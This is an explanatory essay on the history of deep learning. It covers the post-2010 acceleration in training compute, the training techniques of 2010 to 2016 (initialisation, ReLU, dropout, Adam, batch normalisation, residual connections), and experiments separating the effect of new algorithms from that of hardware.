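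Specialised chips may also have sped up progress by drawing researchers towards the same methods. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes this as an advantage of the hardware lottery, but one that risks leaving better ideas unexplored. Neither new chips nor the first switch to GPUs fully explains why ImageNet error fell by about 40% a year from 2012 to 2015. Researchers also went from training networks on two GPUs to eight and then 96, which took money, and they found better training methods.

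## The faster growth of training compute after 2010

Switching from CPUs to GPUs was a one-time gain, but the amount of computation used to train new systems kept growing for years afterwards. This training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. The faster growth may have caused deep learning's success or resulted from it. If it was mostly a result, it is poor evidence that hardware caused the transition.

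### Two ways to estimate training compute

The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Few papers report the total, so others have to work it out. The preferred method, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, is to count the operations:

training compute = 2 · connections · 3 · examples · passes through the data

Each connection needs one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. Backpropagation takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards, so the 3 covers both. When a paper gives too little detail about the network, researchers use the hardware instead:

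training compute = number of chips · rated speed · training time · utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips often have to wait for data.

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) applies both methods to AlexNet. A forward pass on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions, and the forward and backward passes together take about three times that. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, for a total of a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two graphics cards rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second, running for five and a half days at an assumed utilisation of 33%, give almost the same total. The two methods usually agree less closely. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones.

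### The doubling times

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates of training compute for 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers counted only the final training run and left out five systems that used very little compute for their time. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute. To find the margin of error, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two.

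From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a 95% range of 17 to 29. That is close to Moore's law, which suggests that the growth came mostly from better chips. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months, with a range of 4.3 to 9.0. The second figure leaves out some exceptionally large systems, but including them barely changes it.

The difference is easier to see over a longer period:

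growth over eight years = 2^(96 / doubling time in months)

Training compute would grow 23-fold in eight years at the pre-2010 rate and about 120,000-fold at the later rate. Even if the doubling time was 17 months before 2010 and 9 months afterward, growth would be about 50-fold and 1,600-fold. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, used about 660,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had less than eight years earlier. Training it on the two graphics cards used for AlexNet would have taken about 10,000 years.

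Epoch AI, a research group that has continued this dataset, has found similar rates since.

| Source | Systems | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable, 1952–2010 | 1.5-fold | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable, 2010–2022, without the largest | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Among the ten largest at release, 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
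| Epoch AI | Notable, 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is about a billion times AlexNet's compute, which implies that training compute doubled every 5.1 months between the two systems. Estimates for recent commercial systems can be very rough, and Epoch AI's widest margin of error is a factor of 31 in either direction. Even an error that large in the Grok 4 figure would put the doubling time between 4.4 and 6.1 months.

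The trend may be hard to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than that mainly if runs last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips, and both have limits.

### OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months

OpenAI had found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, with compute rising more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months when they restricted their data to the period from September 2012 to December 2017, so the two analyses differ mainly because they cover different periods.

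Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that there was one trend, which slowed slightly after 2017. The second is that much larger systems formed a separate group from late 2015, and OpenAI fitted one line through both groups just as the larger systems were appearing. They favour the second because it better predicts what happened after 2017 and because they think a drastic change in funding explains the large systems. Without those systems, the doubling time was about the same before and after 2017 (4.5 and 4.2 months).

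A five-year trend also depends heavily on a few estimates. OpenAI's ratio implies at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 200 times less. With the lower figure, compute doubled every 5.8 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, is the largest system before 2018 on Epoch AI's list. The doubling time up to that system is 3.5 months, which seems to support OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months. But OpenAI reached nearly the same total for Google's system only by multiplying its hardware estimate by about 32, to allow roughly for the extra data used to train the production version. Without that factor, the doubling time is 5.4 months. The longer record is a better guide than OpenAI's figure.

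### How firm the break is

Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from before 2010, about one for every three years, but the long period partly makes up for the small sample. Their fitted line rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so a tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time by only two or three months. OpenAI also found a doubling time of about two years for 1959 to 2012.

The sample is a greater concern because it contains only notable systems. After 2012, a very large training run could help make a system notable, which would exaggerate the recent trend. Sevilla and colleagues expect that adding less-cited papers evenly across the decades would lower the trend lines without changing their slopes. This would not hold if compute had become more important to a system's notability, but this bias could hardly explain the whole gap between 23-fold and 120,000-fold growth.

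The date of the break is much less certain than its size. Starting the second period in 2012 instead of 2010 gives doubling times of 19.6 months before the break and 5.7 months after it, almost the same as with the 2010 date. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 for historical reasons, such as the early success of deep networks in speech recognition. We therefore cannot tell from the compute figures alone whether the faster growth started before or after AlexNet.

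A simple switch from CPUs to GPUs should have caused a jump in training compute around 2010, followed by growth at the old rate. Compute instead grew faster, with no visible jump. A jump would be easy to miss, however, because laboratories adopted GPUs at different times and compute varied widely between systems. Among the notable systems of 2017 on Epoch AI's list, the largest used over 300,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

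### The much larger systems from late 2015

Starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, some companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Sevilla and colleagues put 16 systems in this group and found that their training compute doubled every 9.9 months, while compute for the remaining systems grew as fast as before.

It is doubtful that the largest systems were a separate group. Sevilla and colleagues picked them by eye, then chose a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of the time to match their selection. Other thresholds give similar growth rates, but any threshold will separate the top of a wide spread from the rest. They say they are not confident in the distinction.

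Epoch AI later dropped this definition and tracked systems that were among the ten largest when they came out. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2024, slowing to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. This analysis excluded AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as outliers. Epoch AI has since lowered its compute estimates for both so much that neither stands out, which weakens the case for a separate group. The new estimates also undermine a 2021 claim by Alex Lyzhov, cited by Sevilla and colleagues, that growth had stalled. Lyzhov's evidence was that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but on the current figures it used almost 500 times as much.

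### Better chips, more chips and longer training

The hardware formula shows where the growth came from. The table uses OpenAI's figures for three systems from earlier sections and leaves out the extra factor of 32 for Google.

| System | GPUs | Rated speed of each, trillion operations a second | Days of training | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 1 |
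| Encoder-decoder for translation, 2014 | 8 | 3.5 | 10 | 16 |
| Google's translation system, 2016 | 96 | 8.5 | 9 | 420 |

From AlexNet to Google's system, the number of chips rose 48-fold, their speed 5.4-fold and the training time 1.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. More chips account for 64% of the growth in training compute, faster chips for 28% and longer training for 8%. Other pairs of systems would give different shares.

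Epoch AI did the same calculation for the largest systems since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold, so they accounted for about 40%, 33% and 27% of the growth in compute. More chips were still the largest source of growth, but longer training had become important too. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI considers training runs much longer than a year unlikely, so growth from longer training will run out before long.

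Chip speed grew about 1.5-fold a year between AlexNet and Google's system and 1.4-fold a year after 2018, close to the 1.5-fold annual growth in total training compute before 2010. Apart from the initial switch to GPUs, nearly all the extra growth therefore came from using more chips for longer, which was expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

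### Did compute cause the success of the methods, or the reverse?

AlexNet is good evidence that compute made neural networks work. It largely used the design of LeCun's 1990s networks, on a much larger scale. Training it took more than 2,000 times as much compute as the pre-2010 trend gives for 2010. At the old growth rate, training compute would not have reached AlexNet's level until about 2030.

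AlexNet's two gaming cards were cheap, so the pre-2010 trend in training compute shows what researchers chose to use rather than what they could afford. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that a "compute overhang" existed between 2010 and 2018, when experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Developers could expand training runs quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP, after which further growth required large dedicated clusters.

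Compute alone was not enough to make a network influential. Epoch AI lists Google's 16,000-core network of 2012 at 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, slightly more than AlexNet, but Google's network had far less influence.

There is a strong case that better methods caused much of the growth in compute. AI had gone through several booms and busts before 2012, but OpenAI found that they had little effect on the compute used for training. If money and enthusiasm had been enough, the earlier booms should have increased it too. Researchers presumably had little reason to buy more compute for methods that gained little from it. For example, GPUs had made support vector machines much faster but no more accurate.

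In machine translation, too, a new design came before the increase in compute. A translation network from Oxford used 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for training in October 2013. Eleven months later, the encoder-decoder of Sutskever and colleagues used 5.6 × 10¹⁹, about 6,000 times as much. Chips cannot have improved nearly that much in a year. The new design gave researchers a reason to use compute they could already buy, and Google's funding helped.

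Researchers also needed better methods to use many chips at once. OpenAI reports that from 2014 to 2016, splitting the training examples among more GPUs brought diminishing returns, so larger runs had limited value. Techniques such as processing much bigger batches of examples then allowed researchers to use more chips effectively.

Several important ideas needed little compute. The first attention network for translation used 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about three times as much as AlexNet. The Transformer used 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2017, less than a twentieth of the lower estimate for Google's 2016 system. These totals cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments that led to each design. Cheap GPUs may have helped a good deal by speeding up those experiments.

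Most likely, GPUs first made old network designs competitive, and the success of those networks then made it worthwhile to buy far more compute, which produced further gains. If so, the one-time switch to GPUs helped start the deep learning transition, while the faster growth in training compute was mainly a result of the transition. The very large corporate training runs began three years after AlexNet, which fits this order.

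Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. Even if that is correct, the same compute might have produced much less improvement with the methods of 2010, and developers might never have bought it without better methods.

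## The training techniques of 2010 to 2016

Faster chips let researchers build networks with more layers, but extra layers often made a network harder to train. A few short pieces of code, most published between 2010 and 2015, removed much of this difficulty. They are good evidence that deep learning opened up a supply of easy ideas if they were new and took little effort to find. If they were old, or useless without GPUs, they instead support the view that progress came from computing power.

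### Vanishing and exploding gradients

In a network with one unit per layer, each step of backpropagation from one layer to the layer before it multiplies the gradient by the weight w between the two units and by the slope f′ of the nonlinearity:

gradient at layer l = gradient at layer l+1 · w · f′

The slope of the logistic function is never more than 1/4. With weights of 1, ten layers therefore shrink the gradient to at most about a millionth of its size, according to a calculation in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026). The slope is far smaller when a unit is saturated, meaning its output is close to 0 or 1. Gradients can also grow. In an example from *Practical Aspects on Solving Differential Equations Using Deep Learning* (2024), each of seven layers triples the gradient, making it 2,187 times as large. In very deep networks, even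 factors close to 1 have large effects. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 per layer shrinks the gradient about 38,000-fold, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000-fold.

A program can cap gradients that are too large, but vanishing gradients are harder to fix because a step size big enough to train the first layers would change the last layers too much. Researchers have known about the problem since the early 1990s, and *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* (2014) traces it to work by Sepp Hochreiter and by Yoshua Bengio. In *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, Hanin (2018) groups the remedies by whether they change the network's architecture, its initial weights or its nonlinearity.

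### Layer-by-layer pre-training

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, avoided sending gradients through many layers by training one layer at a time. The program feeds an image v⁰ to the bottom layer and computes the activity h⁰ of the layer above. It then runs the same weights backwards to reconstruct the image as v¹, and computes h¹ from the reconstruction. For the weight between units i and j, the update is proportional to

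v⁰_i · h⁰_j − v¹_i · h¹_j

averaged over the examples. This strengthens connections between units that are active together more often on real images than on reconstructions. When the layer is finished, the program freezes its weights and treats its outputs as the data for the next layer. A slower procedure then adjusts all the layers together.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network got 125 of 10,000 test images wrong. A support vector machine got 140 wrong, and the best ordinary backpropagation network got 151 wrong. Training took about a week in MATLAB on one 3 GHz processor.

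The gain was small, and the comparison left out convolutional networks, whose structure builds in knowledge of image layout. LeCun's 1998 network, trained by backpropagation, had already made only 95 errors. Even without convolution, backpropagation could work much better than its reputation suggested. An earlier network with two hidden layers had an error rate of 2.95%, and a later one with a single, larger hidden layer reached 1.53% thanks to small initial weights, a different error measure and gentler learning.

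Pre-training added little accuracy in speech recognition too, so it probably mattered more for changing researchers' minds than for improving results. Bengio and colleagues write that it helped overcome the accepted view that deep networks were hard to train, but became much less relevant to that problem once researchers could use rectified units and residual connections. It remained useful for learning from large amounts of unlabelled data.

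### Scaled initial weights

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked why training from random weights went so badly. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the inputs and weights are independent and average zero, the variance of the sum is n · Var(w) times the variance of the inputs. To keep signals at the same strength from layer to layer, n · Var(w) should be 1. The same holds for gradients travelling backwards, except that n is then the number of units in the next layer. Glorot and Bengio chose a compromise:

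Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

The usual rule drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, giving them a variance of 1/(3n). The variance of the gradient therefore fell by two-thirds at each layer. When all the layers are the same size, the new rule only multiplies every initial weight by √3, or about 1.7.

The table gives test errors for networks with five hidden layers. Tanh is an S-shaped function like the logistic one, but its outputs range from −1 to 1.

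| Nonlinearity and initial weights | Drawn shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, scaled weights | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |

In relative terms, scaling the weights cut the error by 43% on computer-drawn triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, but by only 3% to 7% on the other three datasets. The experiments also showed that the simple account of vanishing gradients was incomplete, because even with the usual weights, the gradients for the weights started out about equally large in every layer. A weight's gradient is the product of the signal coming forwards and the gradient coming backwards. Early layers have strong signals and weak gradients, late layers have the reverse, and the two effects cancel.

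*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) adapted the rule to rectified linear units. These units output zero for about half of their inputs, which halves the signal's mean square, so the initial weights need a variance of 2/n instead of 1/n. Without the correction, signals shrink by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 2,000-fold over 22 layers and 33,000-fold over 30. In the paper's tests, a 22-layer network learned with either rule, but a 30-layer network learned only with the new one.

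Their calculation also explains why Oxford's VGG team had trouble training deeper networks in 2014. The team gave all its initial weights the same spread, which in one of its networks would shrink gradients 17,000-fold between the tenth convolutional layer and the second. To get deeper networks to learn at all, the team first trained a shallower one and copied its weights into them.

Better initial weights made deeper networks trainable, but not more accurate. Top-1 error is the share of images for which a system's best guess is wrong. With 14 layers, it was 33.9% under the old rule for setting initial weights and 33.8% under the new one. The 30-layer network did worse, at 38.6%.

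### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit computes

f(x) = max(0, x)

The rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so gradients pass through active units without shrinking. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot et al., 2011) found that networks of these units could reach their best results without pre-training when trained on large labelled datasets. The AlexNet team reported that a small convolutional network with rectified units reached a given training error on CIFAR-10 six times as fast as one with tanh units.

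The rectified linear unit needs one line of code and less arithmetic than the functions it replaced. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the same function in a vision network in 1969. Bengio and colleagues write that neuroscientists had long proposed it and that its success in training deep networks was unexpected.

Kaiming He and colleagues soon tried to improve on the rectified linear unit by letting the network learn a slope for negative inputs instead of fixing it at zero. In their 14-layer network, this reduced top-1 error from 33.8% to 32.7% with 13 extra parameters. That was a larger gain than their better-known rule for setting initial weights brought at that depth.

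### Dropout and Adam

Dropout reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples. For each example, the program multiplies the hidden units' outputs by random zeros and ones, switching off each unit with a fixed probability, often one half, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. After training, it uses all the units and scales their weights down to compensate. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) dropped both hidden units and pixels, which reduced the number of MNIST errors from 160, the best published result for an ordinary network, to about 110. Dropout makes training longer, and the AlexNet team found that it roughly doubled the number of steps needed.

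Adam, published by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba in 2014, changes how the program uses gradients. It gives each weight its own step size, based on running averages of the weight's gradient g and of g²:

m ← 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g

v ← 0.999 · v + 0.001 · g²

w ← w − step · m / √v

This description leaves out two small corrections. A weight whose gradients are consistently small gets relatively larger steps, which partly offsets differences between layers. Glorot and Bengio had already tested two versions of separate step sizes, one from 1998, and found that they helped on the drawn shapes, though less than scaling the initial weights did.

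Adam contributed little to the advances in image recognition. Kingma and Ba found that it only marginally improved on gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past steps) for convolutional networks, and the record-setting ImageNet networks of 2015 all used momentum rather than Adam. Adam became more important for language models.

### Batch normalisation

Careful initial weights keep signals at a sensible strength only at the start of training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescaled them at every step. For each unit, the program computes the mean μ and variance σ² of its input x over the current batch of examples, then replaces x with y:

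x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = a · x̂ + b

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns a and b, so it can undo the rescaling if that works better.

Researchers had known since at least 1998 that networks learn faster when their inputs are normalised to zero mean and equal variance, and Gülçehre and Bengio had put a similar step inside a network in 2013. Normalisation was hard to combine with gradient descent because a constant added to a unit cancels out when the mean is subtracted. If the gradient calculation leaves out the subtraction, training keeps increasing the constant without changing the output, and in Ioffe and Szegedy's early experiments the network diverged. They solved this by backpropagating through the mean and variance as well.

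They tested this on a variant of Google's winning network from the 2014 ImageNet contest.

| Version | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With a step size 5 times as large and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With a step size 30 times as large and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

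The abstract reports that the same accuracy took 14 times fewer training steps, but batch normalisation alone made training only 2.3 times as fast. The rest of the speedup came from changes such as a higher learning rate, weaker regularisation and better shuffling of the images. But some of these changes depended on normalisation. When Ioffe and Szegedy multiplied the original network's learning rate by five without normalisation, its weights grew to infinity.

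Batch normalisation also provided some of the benefits of other techniques. It allowed the team to remove dropout from the versions trained with larger steps. A version with logistic units reached 69.8% accuracy, while the original design never did better than guessing with those units. If batch normalisation had come first, rectified units would have looked like a modest refinement. Adding up each paper's reported gain would therefore count some of the same progress twice.

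Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalisation worked because it kept the distribution of each layer's inputs stable during training. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by adding random, constantly changing noise after the normalisation. The distributions became less stable than in a network without normalisation, but training was still about as fast as with normalisation alone. They concluded that normalisation helps by making the error change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes larger steps safe.

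*Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that batch normalization does not work with one example at a time and that statistics from a small batch may not represent the whole dataset.

### Residual connections

By 2015 these techniques allowed networks with dozens of layers to learn, but accuracy still fell beyond a certain depth. The four Microsoft researchers who had worked on initial weights addressed this problem in a second paper that year, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). A deep network can copy a shallower one if its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, so its error on the training images should be no higher. In their experiments it was higher, which rules out overfitting as the cause. Vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, since the networks used batch normalisation and their gradients were of healthy size. Training for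 three times as many steps did not solve the problem.

Their remedy was to add the input of each small group of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

If a group of layers should ideally leave its input x unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which seems to be easier than learning to copy x. Adding x also gives gradients a direct path back, because the slope of y = F(x) + x is the slope of F plus 1.

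| Top-1 error on ImageNet | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without residual connections | 27.9% | 28.5% |
| With residual connections | 27.9% | 25.0% |

The connections helped the 18-layer network learn faster but barely changed its accuracy. With them, error kept falling with depth, to 22.9% at 50 layers and 21.4% at 152. The 152-layer network needed 58% as many operations per image as VGG's 19-layer network, so the gain did not come from more arithmetic per image.

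Connections that skip layers predate residual networks. Kaiming He and colleagues cite textbooks from the 1990s that describe a direct link from a network's input to its output. The LSTM of 1997 carries information from step to step in a similar way. Highway networks, published a few months before the residual paper, had skip connections with learned gates that could close. He and colleagues simplified the design by removing the gates, so the path was always open. Their explanation of why plain deep networks fail was a conjecture, and residual connections are not the only solution. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) cites a 2018 experiment that trained a 10,000-layer network with no aid other than carefully chosen initial weights.

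### How much the techniques cost to find

| Technique | Authors | Hardware in a typical experiment | Change to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer pre-training, 2006 | 3 | One processor, about a week | A separate training stage |
| Scaled weights, 2010 | 2 | | One constant |
| Rectified units, 2011 | 3 | Two graphics cards (AlexNet) | One line |
| Dropout, 2012 | 5 | Two graphics cards (AlexNet) | A few lines |
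| Adam, 2014 | 2 | | A few lines |
| Scaled weights for rectified units, 2015 | 4 | Four to eight GPUs, three to four weeks | One constant |
| Batch normalisation, 2015 | 2 | Google's distributed system | About ten lines |
| Residual connections, 2015 | 4 | Two GPUs (CIFAR-10) | One addition |

Only eighteen people wrote these eight papers, because several worked on more than one. The code estimates assume a modern library that computes gradients automatically. Without one, a programmer adding batch normalisation would also have to derive and write six gradient formulas. Bengio and colleagues credit free software such as Theano, Torch and Caffe with making complicated networks easy to train and reuse. Better software therefore made each idea easier to test and helped it spread.

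Some of the experiments needed little compute. The 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 trained on 64,000 batches of 128 small images. Counting the operations gives a training total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly one-fortieth of AlexNet's. Once researchers had batch normalisation, a university group with two graphics cards like those used to train AlexNet could have discovered that residual connections work. The contest-winning networks needed much more compute, but they mainly demonstrated the idea at full size.

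The eight papers, however, understate the effort needed to find the techniques, because they are the successes. Other teams worked on ideas that few people use today, such as random walk initialisation and normalisation propagation, and many failed experiments were never published. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that a typical software library contains more than a dozen rules for initial weights. A fair estimate of research productivity would divide the gains by all this effort. The successes show only that a small team could find an important improvement, but that is still good evidence that the field had many easy ideas left.

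### Would they have helped in the 1990s?

Many of these techniques used old ideas, so researchers could have adopted them earlier. The benefits would probably have been modest, because most of the techniques help deep networks far more than shallow ones. Residual connections made almost no difference to accuracy in an 18-layer network, and neither did the 2015 rule for initial weights in a 14-layer one. LeCun's seven-layer network of 1998 trained well without either.

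Slow computers also made deeper networks hard to study. The networks that Glorot and Bengio trained on drawn shapes had about 5 million weights, and each was trained on about 50 million examples, so one run took about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. On a workstation doing 100 million operations a second, a plausible speed for the mid-1990s, that run would have taken almost six months, and they needed many runs to compare nonlinearities, initial weights and depths. Training the 110-layer residual network on the same workstation would have taken about four years.

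Some improvements, such as rectified units and better initial weights for small networks, would have been feasible on earlier computers. Glorot and Bengio also found that an error measure based on the log probability of the right answer worked much better than the traditional squared error, and they noted that others had observed this in 1988. Neglect therefore explains part of the delay, as it may have in speech recognition. But the largest gains required deep networks, which needed a lot of compute, so GPUs seem to have made old ideas more useful and the missing details easier to find. Andrej Karpathy later tested the combined effect of newer techniques on a 1989 network.

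### Retraining a 2015 network

Later work suggests that the networks of 2015 scored below their potential because nobody yet knew how best to train them. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the design of the 50-layer residual network and changed only the training. They used a newer optimiser, a different error measure and stronger distortions of the training images, including blends of two pictures. Top-1 error fell to 19.6%, from the 22.9% that He and colleagues had reported, even though the original figure averaged predictions over ten crops of each image and the new one used a single crop.

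Better training therefore improved the 50-layer network by at least 3.3 points, more than twice the 1.4 points that He and colleagues gained by tripling its depth to 152 layers. Some of the improvement came from more compute, since the new version made 600 passes through the data and the original made about 120. But a version trained for 100 passes on smaller images had an error of only 21.9%.

This result makes it harder to credit progress to particular inventions. A paper that trains a new design with the latest methods and compares it with an old design's published score will exaggerate the value of the new design. The result also suggests that many small adjustments to training together matter about as much as a famous idea. Each adjustment takes little compute on its own, but finding a good combination takes many training runs, so this kind of progress depends on compute for experiments.

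### Which techniques survive in 2025 and 2026

Companies publish little about the design of their best systems, but open language models give a fair idea of current practice. Residual connections have lasted best and are standard in Transformers. Normalisation is also standard, but not in its 2015 form, batch normalisation. Qwen3, a family of language models that Alibaba released in 2025, instead rescales each word's list of numbers separately, so the result does not depend on the batch. Batch normalisation remains common in convolutional networks.

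Language models now mostly use smoother activation functions instead of rectified units. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, from 2026, still covers both, along with initial weights that preserve variance. Variants of Adam remain widely used, but Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 with a method based on Muon, a newer optimiser. Dropout has become less important for large language models because they train on most of their text only a few times and so have less opportunity to memorise it.

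Little of the 2006 pre-training method is still used except its name. Developers of language models use the term for the long first stage of training on unlabelled text, but they train all the layers together by backpropagation, which the 2006 method was designed to avoid.

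## Two experiments that separate ideas from hardware

To measure how much the new techniques were worth, we would ideally test the techniques and the new hardware separately. Two experiments on handwritten digits came close to this. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added later techniques to a network from 1989, and in 2010 a group in Switzerland trained an old kind of network on a GPU.

### A 1989 network with later techniques

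In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read digits from American postal codes. Karpathy rebuilt it as closely as the paper allowed for his blog post *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). The network has 9,760 parameters and learns from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

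The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and drew samples of the original sizes, with 2,007 digits for testing. The rebuilt network misclassified 4.09% of these, compared with 5.00% for the original network on its own test set. He then made the following changes one at a time, keeping each one.

| Change | Passes through the data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
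| None (rebuilt 1989 network) | 23 | 4.09% |
| Error measure based on log probability | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 23 | 3.59% |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 1.59% |

Error fell by 61% with the same data and a network of the same size. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes this as an improvement without additional compute. That is true of the compute needed to read a digit, but training took 3.5 times as many passes through the data, which Karpathy estimates would have taken almost 12 days in 1989 instead of three. The changes that needed no extra passes cut error by only 12%. Extra passes did little for the original network, so the gain required both the new techniques and longer training.

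Shifting the images helped most, and a programmer in 1989 could have done that in a few lines. The better error measure and rectified units were old ideas too, but rectified units made little difference on their own. He credits most of the last improvement to dropout, which was new in 2012.

With 2,007 test digits, chance could move an error rate of 4% by almost a percentage point either way, so the first two changes are hard to judge. The total drop from 82 mistakes to 32 is much too large to be luck, but it might have been smaller on the original digits. In a companion paper, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues report that their training and test sets both contained many ambiguous, unclassifiable or even misclassified examples, which better techniques could not have fixed.

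### More data, a larger network and a vision transformer

Karpathy also trained both versions on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many.

| Test error | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 techniques | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Later techniques | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The extra data removed 1.35 percentage points of error from the old version but only 0.34 from the improved one. The later techniques removed 2.50 points without the extra data. The separate gains add up to 3.85 points, but data and techniques together removed only 2.84. The gains overlap because shifted images, dropout and extra data all reduce overfitting.

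More data would not have slowed down the finished network, but training would have taken much longer. Training the old version on the larger set took 100 passes, which meant processing 30 times as many examples as in the original training. That would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation.

He did not test a larger network, but he expected one to bring further gains because he was running out of easy improvements at the original size. In his view, a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer to keep improving the system.

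He tried a vision transformer, a more recent design that divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them to one another. He shrank it to roughly the number of parameters and operations in the 1989 network, but could not match the convolutional network's accuracy. One informal attempt is weak evidence, but we would expect this failure if the design needs large scale to work well.

### Old networks on a new graphics card

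Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) suspected that plain deep networks had done badly on MNIST only because nobody had trained large ones for long enough. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they used networks that connected every unit to every unit in the next layer. They trained them with ordinary backpropagation from random weights, without convolution, pre-training or momentum. Training ran 40 times as fast on a GTX 280 graphics card as on a CPU.

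| Hidden layers | Weights, millions | Hours of training | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, while the best earlier systems, both convolutional, got 39 and 40 wrong. A difference of four errors could easily be luck, but the plain network had at least matched more complicated ones. Without the GPU, training it would have taken about six months. On the CPUs of the late 1990s, which the group considered at least 20 times slower, it would have taken more than ten years.

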